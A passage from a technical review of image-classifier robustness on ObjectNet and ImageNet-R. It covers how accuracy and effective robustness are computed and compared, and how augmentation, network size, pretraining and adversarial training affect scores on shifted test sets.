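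The viewing-time experiment by Mayo and colleagues allowed people and models one answer per image and compared ImageNet with ObjectNet. Under controlled laboratory conditions, twelve people recognised nearly 100% of the images they saw for ten seconds. Workers doing the same task online were about ten points less accurate. The images were cropped around the object, and people performed almost equally well on the two datasets. Models showed a larger difference between the datasets, especially on images that people needed longer to recognise. In nearly all model families, larger models did better on the easy images but hardly any better on the hard ones. The exception was CLIP, which learns from captioned web images.

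Viewing time matters more for people when objects are turned further from their usual pose. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed 24 people renders of 51 kinds of object with no background and asked them to choose between two names for each image. Five vision networks chose between the same pairs. All five were fine-tuned on ImageNet, and most were pretrained on much larger datasets.

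| | Upright objects | Turned objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the networks' 67.1% is about what a viewer would get by recognising a third of the objects and guessing the rest. Part of the networks' disadvantage came from the choice of images, because Ollikka and colleagues had picked nearly half the turned poses because they had fooled another network, EfficientNet. On the poses that EfficientNet got right, the five networks averaged 80% and people were still close to 100%.

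Ollikka and colleagues found that people lost 20 points on turned objects shown for 40 milliseconds. Mayo and colleagues, however, found that ObjectNet needed about as much viewing time as ImageNet. The images used probably explain the difference. Ollikka and colleagues compared the same object upright and turned, often in extreme poses. ObjectNet's rotations include some close to the usual position, and workers followed the specified rotations only approximately. ImageNet's photographs are also hard in other ways, which raises the viewing time they need.

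People given little time to look and networks had similar scores but made different mistakes. The networks' errors agreed with one another more than with people's, even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. All five networks labelled a turned stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs look like matches, while most people recognised it from its overall structure. People confused a jellyfish with a lampshade, which has a similar outline, but the networks could use the pattern on the jellyfish's surface. These few examples fit the evidence from ImageNet-R that these networks depend heavily on local detail.

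Not every neural network fails on turned objects. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model that takes both images and text, chose the right name for 97.7% of them, about as often as people with no time limit. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the same generation, did much worse, at 84.8% and 62.5%.

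## How scores are computed and compared

Barbu and colleagues found that ResNet-152 recognised 29% of the ObjectNet photographs in classes shared with ImageNet. Taesiri and colleagues later reported 36% for ResNet-50, a smaller network from the same family with lower ImageNet accuracy. ResNet-50 is unlikely to be seven points better, so the two groups probably computed accuracy differently. Researchers have to make several choices to turn a network's 1,000 scores per image into a single accuracy.

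### Matching the classes

All 200 ImageNet-R classes are also ImageNet classes, so matching them takes no judgement. ObjectNet's classes come from a list of household objects, and some correspond to several ImageNet classes. For instance, ImageNet has no general chair class, but it has folding chairs, rocking chairs and barber chairs, so it is fair to accept "folding chair" as the label for an ordinary kitchen chair. Hugging Face's copy of ObjectNet therefore includes a list of the ImageNet classes that overlap with each ObjectNet class.

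Researchers can use such a list in two ways. Let $M(c)$ be the set of ImageNet classes matched to ObjectNet class $c$, and let $p_k(x)$ be the probability that the network gives to ImageNet class $k$ for image $x$. The simpler rule takes the most probable ImageNet class and accepts it if it belongs to $M(y)$, where $y$ is the correct ObjectNet class. The alternative adds up the probabilities within each set,

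$$P_c(x) = \sum_{k \in M(c)} p_k(x),$$

and picks the ObjectNet class with the largest total. Suppose a network looks at a chair and gives 0.25 to "folding chair", 0.20 to "rocking chair" and 0.30 to "plunger". Under the simpler rule it answers "plunger" and is wrong. Under the other rule the chair classes total 0.45 and it is right. Adding probabilities uses more of the network's output, but it favours ObjectNet classes with many ImageNet counterparts.

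Borji's repository *ObjectNet Reanalysis and Annotations* (2020) follows the simpler rule, and the official ObjectNet Challenge appears to do the same. According to the challenge's *Creating your Docker image from the PyTorch template*, the example code converts a network's predicted ImageNet labels to ObjectNet labels by default, and a second script then computes top-1 and top-5 accuracy.

### Answers outside the shared classes

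An ImageNet network can also answer with a class that the test set lacks. ObjectNet contains no animals, but nothing stops a network from labelling a mug "goldfish". A researcher can count that as an error, or can *mask* the other outputs, which means ignoring them and taking the best answer among the classes the test covers. If $s_k(x)$ is the score for class $k$ and $K$ is the set of shared ImageNet classes, the two predictions are

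$$\hat{y}_{\text{all}}(x) = \arg\max_{1 \le k \le 1000} s_k(x), \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{masked}}(x) = \arg\max_{k \in K} s_k(x).$$

Masking cannot lower top-1 accuracy. If the correct class has the highest of all 1,000 scores, it still has the highest score after masking, because it is in $K$. Some wrong answers become right because masking removes every class that scored above the correct one.

Papers differ in how they score ObjectNet. Taori and colleagues masked the outputs for classes outside the test set, for both ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Borji's code ranks all 1,000 outputs, so predicting a class that is not in ObjectNet, such as "goldfish", counts as an error. This may partly explain why his scores on whole photographs were lower than the published ones, a gap he attributed to a difference in image preparation. The contest instructions do not specify how to treat a predicted label that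 has no ObjectNet counterpart.

The README of the ImageNet-R repository does not give a scoring rule either, but the published error rates suggest that scoring masks the other 800 ImageNet classes, so a network cannot give them as answers. ResNet-50's error on ImageNet photographs is about 24% over all 1,000 classes and 7.9% over ImageNet-R's 200. Without masking, leaving near-identical classes off the list would not help, because a network could still answer "Norfolk terrier" for a similar breed that stayed on it. The 200 classes would then need to have about a third of the average ImageNet error rate, which seems unlikely for a list with 31 dog breeds.

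Masking suits ImageNet-R, which was purposely built without confusable classes. The case is weaker for ObjectNet, because its 113 shared classes are simply its overlap with ImageNet, not a designed list. Masking also limits the network's answers to these household objects. A robot in a real kitchen has no such hint, and mistaking a mug for a goldfish would matter there. Masked or unmasked scoring gives a usable comparison if the researcher applies the same rule to every model and to both sets of images. Comparing a masked ObjectNet score with an unmasked ImageNet score would make the drop look too small.

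### Preparing the images and averaging the results

Taori and colleagues removed ObjectNet's red border by cropping two pixels from each side. The crop should come before resizing, which blends the red into neighbouring pixels. The usual ImageNet preparation shrinks the shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224, which would cut off the border anyway, so leftover red is mainly a problem for code that feeds the whole image to the model.

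The size and scaling of the image must also match those used to train the network. The contest instructions tell entrants to set both, and give the example of Inception-v3, which takes images 299 pixels wide.

ImageNet has fifty validation images for each class, so averaging over images and averaging over classes give the same result. The two averages differ on ObjectNet, whose shared classes have between 55 and 284 images each. One notebook in Borji's repository records AlexNet's accuracy on cropped objects from 26 classes, one of which has only three images. Averaging over classes gives 14.0%, while weighting by the number of images gives 14.9%. This difference of about one point is small compared with a 40-point drop in accuracy, but it is as large as many reported gains.

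### The robustness gap

The *robustness gap* is the simplest way to compare the two scores. Write $\text{acc}_1(f)$ for the accuracy of model $f$ on ImageNet and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ for its accuracy on the shifted test set, both over the matched classes:

$$\text{gap}(f) = \text{acc}_1(f) - \text{acc}_2(f).$$

For ResNet-50, the error rates from Hendrycks and colleagues convert to accuracies of 92.1% on the 200 ImageNet classes and 36.1% on ImageNet-R, a gap of 56.0 points. Using the model's 76% accuracy over all 1,000 classes instead would understate the gap as 40 points. On ObjectNet, using the 1,000-class accuracy would slightly overstate the gap, because the classes it shares with ImageNet are a little harder than the average ImageNet class.

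Sampling error accounts for little of the 56.0-point gap. The validation set has 10,000 images for the 200 classes and ImageNet-R has 30,000, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.3 points, and the gap has a 95% margin of error of about 0.8 points. This margin doesn't include the effects of choices about matching and masking, which can be larger.

The gap is a poor way to rank models, though, because a model can have a smaller gap by being less accurate on ImageNet. A network that guesses at random has almost no gap. In the same experiments, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a gap of 43.5 points, 12.5 less than the ordinary one, but it was less accurate on both sets of images, scoring 74.9% on ImageNet and 31.4% on ImageNet-R.

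A model that is better at recognising objects in general will usually also do better on the drawings in ImageNet-R and the overturned chairs in ObjectNet, so higher accuracy on these datasets does not necessarily mean that the model handles the shift better. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues measured how far a model's accuracy on the shifted dataset exceeds what its ImageNet accuracy would predict.

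### Effective and relative robustness

The expected accuracy comes from a baseline function $\beta$, which takes an ImageNet accuracy and returns the shifted accuracy that a standard model of that quality achieves. The *effective robustness* of a model is its distance above the baseline:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)).$$

To find $\beta$, Taori and colleagues used only models trained on the standard ImageNet-1K training set without any method meant to increase robustness. They converted each accuracy $p$ to its logit,

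$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

fitted a straight line through the converted points, and converted the line's predictions back to accuracies. The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to win, and a line fitted on it can never predict an accuracy below 0% or above 100%.

The results from Hendrycks and colleagues show why the choice of scale matters. ResNet-152 scores 93.2% on ImageNet images from the 200 classes and 41.3% on ImageNet-R. In ordinary percentages, a straight line through ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 rises 4.7 points on ImageNet-R for each point on ImageNet. Extended down to the adversarially trained network's ImageNet accuracy of 74.9%, the line gives an ImageNet-R accuracy of minus 45%. A line through the same two models on the logit scale gives 8%.

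An invented baseline makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose standard models obey

$$\text{logit}(y) = \text{logit}(x) - 2,$$

where $x$ is ImageNet accuracy and $y$ is accuracy on the shifted set. Subtracting 2 from a logit divides the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A model with 80% on ImageNet has odds of 4 to 1, which become 0.54 to 1, or 35.1%.

| ImageNet accuracy | Shifted accuracy on the line | Gap |
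|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.9% | 38.1 points |
| 80% | 35.1% | 44.9 points |
| 90% | 54.9% | 35.1 points |
| 95% | 72.0% | 23.0 points |

All four models have an effective robustness of zero, but their gaps still shrink from 80% upwards. A gap that narrows as models improve therefore doesn't prove that they have become more robust.

Suppose a model scores 80% on ImageNet and 42% on the shifted set. The line predicts 35.1% on the shifted set, so the model's effective robustness is +6.9 points. A second model scores 90% and 50%. The line predicts 54.9%, so the second model's effective robustness is −4.9 points. The second model is the better choice if only accuracy on the shifted images matters, and the two models' accuracy gaps are nearly the same, at 38 and 40 points. Only effective robustness shows a clear difference in how the models handle the shift itself.

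A training method can raise effective robustness while making a model worse. Taori and colleagues therefore added *relative robustness*, the change in shifted accuracy when a method turns model $f$ into model $f'$:

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f).$$

Suppose the model with 80% and 42% started as a standard model with 85% on ImageNet, which the invented line puts at 43.4% on the shifted set. The method lifted the model 6.9 points above the line but lowered its accuracy on the shifted set by 1.4 points. Taori and colleagues call a method useful only if it both lifts a model above the line and raises its accuracy on the shifted set.

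The adversarially trained ResNet-50 has an effective robustness of about +23 points, measured against the rough two-network line, but a relative robustness of −4.7 points (31.4 − 36.1).

### Do standard models fall on a line?

Effective robustness makes sense only if standard models' ImageNet accuracy predicts their accuracy on the shifted test set fairly well. Taori and colleagues collected 204 models, from AlexNet to networks trained on a billion images, and for each shifted test set fitted a line to the 78 models they classed as standard. The line explained 95% of the variation between models on ObjectNet ($r^2 = 0.95$) and, after rounding, 100% on ImageNetV2. They also redrew their plots with accuracy over all 1,000 ImageNet classes on the horizontal axis, to check that restricting ImageNet to the shared classes had not produced the pattern.

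An $r^2$ of 0.95 is high partly because the models range from very weak to very strong. If a group of models varied only a quarter as much in ImageNet accuracy, measured on the logit scale, and scattered just as widely around the line, $r^2$ would be about 0.54. The line is good at predicting that a 2018 network will beat AlexNet on ObjectNet, but it is much less reliable for comparing two networks released in the same year.

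Taori and colleagues report that ImageNet-R follows the same general trend, but some models fall much further from its trend line. The furthest, a model trained on extra data, is 29.1 points above the line. On most of the other shifts, the exceptions deviate by a few points.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found strong linear relationships between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on variants of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10 (a set of tiny photographs in ten classes), on satellite images and on pictures from wildlife cameras. The relationships held across different kinds of model and different amounts of training.

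They also offered an explanation based on a simple model of the data. Let there be two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, whose images have features drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $w$ predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, its accuracy is

$$\text{acc}_1 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \mu}{\sigma \lVert w \rVert}\right).$$

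Suppose the shift multiplies the distance between the classes by $\alpha$ and the noise by $\gamma$. The fraction inside the brackets is then multiplied by $\alpha/\gamma$, so

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1).$$

The relation between the two accuracies does not depend on the classifier's weights, so every linear classifier lies on the same straight line after we apply $\Phi^{-1}$ to both. This transformation behaves much like the logit.

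This works only because the shift affects every direction equally. If a shift adds noise only to texture features, two classifiers with equal accuracy on the original images can have very different accuracy on the shifted ones, because one relied on those features and the other did not. That might be why models scatter more widely on ImageNet-R, which alters texture more than anything else. The argument is only suggestive, since real networks are not linear and ImageNet has far more than two classes.

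### Shifts without a straight line

Among the tests for ImageNet models, ImageNet-A is the clearest exception to the linear relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the test. The relationship bends at ResNet-50's accuracy, so Taori and colleagues had to fit one line below that point and another above it. With a single line, models on one side of the bend would have appeared unusually robust or weak because of how the images were selected.

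The fit was also looser ($r^2 = 0.83$) on YTBB-Robust, a set of 2,530 frames from YouTube videos. Its categories do not align well with ImageNet's, which shows that poor class matching can distort the baseline as well as the gap. Miller and colleagues found weak correlations for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals. A researcher who wants to report effective robustness on a new test set therefore has to plot the standard models first and check whether they fall on a line.

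### The choice of baseline

Even where the line is straight, its position depends on which models count as standard. If someone fits the invented baseline to a different collection of models and gets $\text{logit}(y) = \text{logit}(x) - 1.7$, the model with 80% and 42% has an expected accuracy of 42.2%. Its effective robustness falls from +6.9 points to −0.2, although the model is unchanged.

Deciding which models count as standard takes judgement. Taori and colleagues put networks trained with AutoAugment, which distorts the training photographs according to a learned recipe, among the standard models. They put networks trained with mixup, which blends pairs of photographs, among the robustness interventions. Both methods alter the training images to help a network generalise, and either could reasonably be classified the other way. Standard training also changes over time, so a method treated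 as an intervention one year can become ordinary a few years later. A baseline fitted to the newer models would then include its benefit.

Taori and colleagues acknowledge that on other shifts the baseline might depend on properties besides ImageNet accuracy, such as the network's architecture. If so, using a single baseline for all models would make some look robust only because of their architecture family. Models trained on web images are also a problem, because ImageNet is not an in-distribution test for them.

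Effective robustness is least reliable for models whose ImageNet accuracy is far from that of most standard models, because few points constrain the fitted line there. For example, the line through the two ResNets has a slope of 1.36 and predicts 8% for the adversarially trained ResNet-50. A line with a slope of 1 through the standard ResNet-50's point would predict 13%, cutting the adversarially trained network's effective robustness from 23 points to 19. That value is still positive, but an advantage of two or three points might disappear. An effective robustness figure is therefore easiest to trust when it comes with the list of baseline models and the uncertainty of the fit, which Taori and colleagues estimated by refitting the line to 1,000 random resamples of the models.

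### Can anything predict shifted accuracy better than ImageNet accuracy?

Two models with the same ImageNet accuracy can differ on ObjectNet, so a better predictor would be useful to anyone choosing between them. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, proposed one that needs only ImageNet images. They show a network two photographs of the same class, such as two teapots, and measure the squared distance between the two lists of 1,000 probabilities that it puts out. They do the same for two photographs of different classes. With 2,000 pairs of each kind,

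$$\text{STAMP} = 1 - \frac{SV}{AV},$$

where $SV$ is the average distance for same-class pairs and $AV$ the average for different-class pairs. If $SV$ is 0.3 and $AV$ is 1.5, the score is 0.8. A score of 1 means that the output depends only on the class. A score of 0 means that two teapots get outputs as different as a teapot and a dog.

Accuracy measures only whether a network's top answer is right, while STAMP also reflects how consistently the network separates the classes. STAMP can therefore distinguish a network that classifies both teapots correctly with high confidence from one that barely gets them right. Networks differ in how extreme their probabilities are, so Mahbub and Biswas first rescaled each network's confidence using 2,000 other validation images.

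Mahbub and Biswas tested STAMP on 27 ImageNet models with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree exactly. STAMP's ranking had a correlation of 0.984 with the models' ranking on ObjectNet and 0.911 with their ranking on ImageNet-R. Both are high, but ImageNet accuracy also ranks models well, and Mahbub and Biswas report a direct comparison for only one shifted set of ordinary photographs. On that set, Dollar Street, which shows household objects from homes with different incomes, STAMP's correlation was 0.940 and ImageNet accuracy's was 0.902.

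For ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, they instead report partial correlations, which measure how well STAMP predicts shifted accuracy when ImageNet accuracy is held fixed. The value for ImageNet-R is 0.700. For ObjectNet it is 0.949 in their results table and 0.935 in their text. These correlations are well above zero, so STAMP contains information that ImageNet accuracy lacks. This does not show that STAMP is the better predictor, since ImageNet accuracy could also contain information that STAMP lacks.

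Their figures allow a rough check. With $S$ for STAMP, $T$ for shifted accuracy and $A$ for ImageNet accuracy, the partial correlation is

$$r_{ST \cdot A} = \frac{r_{ST} - r_{SA}\, r_{TA}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{SA}^2)(1 - r_{TA}^2)}}.$$

For Dollar Street, everything except $r_{SA}$ is known, and two values fit, 0.82 and 0.99. Since $r_{SA}$ does not involve the shifted set, it should be the same for the other tests. Putting each value into the formula for ObjectNet gives a correlation of about 0.84 or 0.96 for ImageNet accuracy. STAMP's correlation of 0.984 is higher than either. For ImageNet-R, the possible values run from 0.86 to 0.94. That range includes STAMP's 0.911, so it is unclear which correlation is higher. Mahbub and Biswas's interval for the ImageNet-R correlation, from resampling the 27 models, is also wide, at 0.74 to 0.98.

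In their medical experiments on 44 models that read chest X-rays, the score on the original hospital's labelled test images predicted performance at other hospitals slightly better on average than STAMP did (0.727 against 0.715).

Mahbub and Biswas also expected STAMP's advantage over source accuracy to grow with the size of the shift, and they interpreted their results that way, with the largest advantage on ObjectNet. The ImageNet-R results don't fit this interpretation well. ResNet-50 loses 56 points on ImageNet-R, more than the 40 to 45 that Barbu and colleagues measured on ObjectNet, yet STAMP's partial correlation is much lower on ImageNet-R.

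STAMP gives a ranking, not an expected accuracy, so it cannot replace $\beta$ in the definition of effective robustness. It also needs ImageNet's labels to form same-class pairs, so for natural images it requires the same labelled data as an ordinary accuracy score.

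## Which changes to training raise the scores

Researchers can try to raise scores on ImageNet-R or ObjectNet by changing a network's size, layers, training images or amount of pretraining data. Hendrycks and colleagues tried all four on ImageNet-R, mostly by changing one thing about ResNet-50. The figures are top-1 error rates on the 200 matched classes, so lower is better.

| Network | Error on ImageNet photographs | Error on ImageNet-R | Robustness gap |
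|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 points |
| ResNet-50, CBAM attention modules | 7.0% | 63.2% | 56.2 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 7.0% | 62.8% | 55.8 |
| ResNet-50, speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 54.0 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 51.8 |
| ResNet-152 (larger network) | 6.8% | 58.7% | 51.9 |
| ResNet-50, style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | 49.6 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 50.3 |
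| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |

Larger networks reliably made fewer errors on ImageNet-R. ResNet-152, which has 60 million weights, had an error rate 5.2 percentage points lower than ResNet-50, which has 25.5 million. In the related ResNeXt family, moving from the 50-layer network to the largest 101-layer one cut the error from 62.3% to 57.5%. However, larger networks also do better on ordinary photographs, so they usually move up the trend line without rising above it. Taori and colleagues count them among the standard models that define that line.

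Attention modules did much less. These small extra blocks let a layer weigh its features using information from the whole image, so the network can relate distant parts of an object. One such module, CBAM, lowered ResNet-50's error by 0.7 points on renditions and 0.9 points on photographs. Another, squeeze-and-excitation, made larger networks worse on renditions. Adding it to a mid-sized ResNeXt-101 lowered the error on photographs from 6.8% to 5.9% but raised the error on ImageNet-R from 58.0% to 59.6%. ImageNet accuracy predicts rendition accuracy well across very different networks, but a single design change can raise one and lower the other.

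Pretraining on ImageNet-21K means training a network on the full ImageNet collection, which has about 21,000 classes, and then adapting it to the usual 1,000 classes. Training on ten times as much labelled data raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 1.1 points, not much more than the roughly 0.8 points that sampling error alone could produce. The most likely reason is that ImageNet's collectors asked only for photographs, so the extra millions of images contain few renditions. The same pretraining raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.2% to 11.4%, so the network clearly learned something from the extra data.

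### Data augmentation and DeepAugment

The largest gains came from *data augmentation*, which means training on altered copies of the photographs with their labels unchanged. The simplest version in the table, speckle noise, multiplies each pixel by $1 + x$, where $x$ is drawn at random from a normal distribution, and it raised the score by 1.8 points. AugMix applies random chains of simple edits, such as shifting the picture or reducing its number of colour levels, and raised the score by 5.0 points. Style transfer, which repaints photographs in the manner of artworks, raised it by 5.4 points but lowered the score on ordinary photographs by a point.

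DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced along with ImageNet-R, begins with a network that turns one image into another. They used two: EDSR, which sharpens low-resolution pictures, and CAE, which compresses a picture and rebuilds it. Normally each puts out a picture much like the one it took in. DeepAugment damages the network at random while the picture is passing through. The code first spoils some of the weights, for instance by setting them to zero or reversing their signs, and draws a new set of damaged weights about once every twenty pictures. It also distorts the signal between one block of layers and the next. If $g_1, \dots, g_N$ are the blocks with their damaged weights and $d_1, \dots, d_{N-1}$ are the random distortions, the altered picture is

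$$x' = g_N\Big(d_{N-1}\big(g_{N-1}(\cdots d_1(g_1(x))\cdots)\big)\Big).$$

Each distorted image still shows the same object, so it keeps its label, but the distortion varies between images. The team ran the whole training set through each of the two networks, saved the distorted copies, and trained ResNet-50 on them together with the originals.

The image networks don't need to be good at their original jobs. In a variant called Noise2Net, the team replaced them with a small network whose weights are random and untrained. Each of its four blocks computes

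$$\text{Block}(x) = x + \varepsilon f_\Theta(x),$$

where $\Theta$ stands for the random weights and $\varepsilon$, drawn between 0.375 and 0.75, sets the strength of the distortion. Noise2Net alone brought the error on ImageNet-R to 57.6%, against 57.8% for EDSR and CAE together, and all three brought it to 56.0%. What EDSR and CAE learned about images therefore seems to matter little. A wide range of distortions matters more, which may also be why DeepAugment and AugMix together beat either one alone, at 53.2%.

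These gains largely add to those from using a larger model. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the largest ResNeXt-101 had an error of 57.5% with ordinary training and 47.9% with DeepAugment and AugMix. The lower error is 16.0 points below that of a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, close to the 17.1-point sum of the separate gains from size (6.4) and augmentation (10.7).

The same team published ImageNet-R and the method that did best on it, DeepAugment with AugMix. This is a modest concern, because the team did not tune the individual distortions, and Gavrikov and Keuper later got the same accuracy, 46.8%, when they ran the network through their own code. They also tested NoisyMix, a later augmentation method that mixes noise into the training pictures. It scored 45.8% on ImageNet-R and 77.1% on ImageNet, a point above the original ResNet-50. DeepAugment with AugMix scored a few tenths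 of a point below the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes each photograph slightly, in whatever way raises the network's loss most, and then trains the network to answer correctly anyway:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\delta$ is the change to the picture and $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel may change. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a network trained with $\epsilon = 4/255$ of the full brightness range. It had the narrowest gap in the table between accuracy on photographs and accuracy on renditions, but only because it lost far more accuracy on photographs. Its 68.6% error on renditions was the highest in the table.

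This network was a weak example of the method, with only 53.8% accuracy on the full ImageNet validation set. Gavrikov and Keuper tested a ResNet-50 with adversarial training of the same strength that reached 63.9% on ImageNet and 38.9% on ImageNet-R, the latter three points above its control. Their best ImageNet-R result, 41.0%, came at a quarter of that strength, and doubling the original strength brought accuracy below the control's. So mild adversarial training helps a little, too much hurts, and the quality of the training run matters about as much as the strength. Taori and colleagues found a better case, a network with adversarial training and extra layers that remove noise from its internal features. On ImageNet-R, it was 22.7 points above the trend line and 5.7 points more accurate than the same network without the intervention.

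### Clothes and shop fronts

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested most of these methods on two natural shifts that don't change texture. For the first, *DeepFashion Remixed*, they regrouped an existing collection of clothing photographs by how each was taken. The 48,000 training images show garments that are medium-sized in the frame, partly hidden, and seen from the side or back, with no zoom. Each of the eight test sets changes one of these conditions. A photograph may show several garments, so the score is mean average precision, from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

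The second is StreetView StoreFronts, whose test sets each change one thing: the country, the year or the camera. The classifier trains on 200,000 images from North America and must identify which of 20 kinds of business an image shows.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Storefronts: error in the training countries | Storefronts: error in France | Clothing: score under the training conditions | Clothing: average score on the shifted sets |
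|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2% | 56.7% | 77.6 | 55.1 |
| Speckle noise | 28.5% | 57.4% | 78.9 | 55.8 |
| Style transfer | 29.9% | 59.3% | 80.2 | 57.1 |
| DeepAugment | 30.5% | 59.1% | 79.7 | 56.3 |
| AugMix | 26.6% | 55.4% | 80.4 | 57.3 |

Error on shop photos doubled in France with every training method tested. DeepAugment and style transfer, the two best single methods on ImageNet-R, did worse than ordinary training both in France and in the country where the models were trained. Hendrycks and colleagues attributed the French result to differences in architecture and shop design. They could test only augmentation because each version of the dataset had to be deleted after 30 days, so it is unknown whether a larger network or pretraining would have worked better.

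On clothing images, several methods raised the score on the shifted sets by a point or two, but they raised the score under the training conditions by about as much. For all eight methods tested, including a larger network, attention and pretraining, the difference between the two scores stayed between 22.1 and 23.4 points, compared with 22.5 for ordinary training. Random erasure, which blanks out rectangles of the training pictures to imitate hidden clothes, should have helped most on heavily hidden garments, but it raised the score on them only from 41.2 to 42.6. Style transfer, which doesn't hide any part of the picture, raised it to 43.2.

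The averages hide one large gain. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised the score on clothes that nobody was wearing from 50.5 to 63.0, but it added less than two points for any change in garment size or zoom. The benefit of more data evidently depends on the kind of change.

### Do robustness methods carry over to natural shifts?

These experiments were partly a reply to an early version of a study that Taori and colleagues circulated in late 2019. Its results on ImageNetV2 and video frames suggested that making a network more robust to edited images does little to improve its accuracy on unedited ones. Hendrycks and colleagues responded with ImageNet-R, whose images nobody had edited for the test, and on which augmentation lowered the error by more than ten percentage points. They also cited their 1,000 naturally blurry photographs, on which DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error from 58.7%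 to 51.7%.

The full version of the study by Taori and colleagues covers 86 models that use a robustness method and 30 trained on substantially more data than ImageNet-1K. On most natural shifts, including ObjectNet, the robustness methods gave little or no effective robustness, meaning accuracy beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts. Only training on larger and more diverse data helped on several shifts, and it did not always help. One network trained on 300 million images had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2. More of the same data does not help either. When Taori and colleagues repeatedly halved ImageNet's training set, down to a thirty-second of its size, accuracy fell, but the networks stayed on the ImageNetV2 trend line.

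Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their own tests and confirmed the gain. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix was 10.2 points above the ImageNet-R trend, and the ResNeXt-101 was 11.2 points above it. On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, DeepAugment gave no effective robustness. By then the two groups agreed on almost every measurement. Hendrycks and colleagues had shown that a robustness method can work on a natural shift, but the wider set of tests supports the claim that such methods seldom do.

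The kind of shift explains much of the pattern. Augmentations such as DeepAugment scramble colours, surface patterns and fine detail, which are also what distinguish renditions from photographs. None of them shows the network the underside of a chair or the front of a French pharmacy. Taori and colleagues report correlations that fit this explanation. Among models with a robustness method other than adversarial training, effective robustness to artificial corruptions correlated with effective robustness on ImageNet-R ($r = 0.76$). For ObjectNet, the correlation with robustness to corruptions was 0.06 across all non-standard models.

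Whether relying on texture helps a network also depends on the shift. Wang and colleagues studied frequency shortcuts in ImageNet models and compared ResNet-50 with CCT, a hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer. Both score about 80% on ImageNet. CCT relied on shortcuts more than any other network they tested, yet it beat ResNet-50 by nine points on ImageNet-C, where images keep most of their texture. But on ImageNet-R, shortcuts hurt accuracy.

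This account is only partial, because DeepAugment also gave some effective robustness on video frames, which show ordinary objects in ordinary surroundings. So did adversarial training when networks had to stay correct across neighbouring frames, by an average of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on another. Most of those adversarially trained networks were still less accurate than ordinary ones on the same frames. Frames from compressed video may differ from photographs in their fine detail, so perhaps these methods help with any change in local image statistics, including changes in texture. This is inferred from a handful of test sets. Nobody has tested all of these methods on one set of photographs, varying only the texture and then only the pose.

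### Newer results from ImageNet training

Training recipes that give ResNet-50 similar accuracy on ImageNet can give it quite different accuracy on ImageNet-R. Gavrikov and Keuper tested ten modern recipes, which combine longer training with several augmentations, and the resulting models scored from 35.9% to 43.0% on ImageNet-R. One that scored 79.2% on ImageNet beat another that scored 79.8% by nearly five points on ImageNet-R. The self-supervised methods DINO and SwAV, which learn from unlabelled ImageNet pictures before a final round of training with labels, each scored about 75% on ImageNet and 30% on ImageNet-R. Their ImageNet-R scores were six points below that of the original ResNet-50.

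Augmentation can also cost more than the early results implied. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) gives these accuracies on ordinary ImageNet photographs:

| Training | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.5% |
| AugMix | 69.3% |
| PixMix | 66.9% |
| DeepAugment | 65.1% |
| Style augmentation | 54.4% |

In the experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues, DeepAugment slightly improved accuracy on ordinary photographs, and style transfer cost 1.5 points over all 1,000 classes, a tenth of the 15-point loss here. One possible reason for the larger loss is that few unaltered photographs remained in training. Geirhos and colleagues' network lost 16 points when it trained on stylised photographs alone. The baseline here is also weaker, and a network with less capacity may have more trouble fitting distorted and ordinary pictures at once.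 In either case, a gain on renditions doesn't transfer automatically from one training set-up to another.

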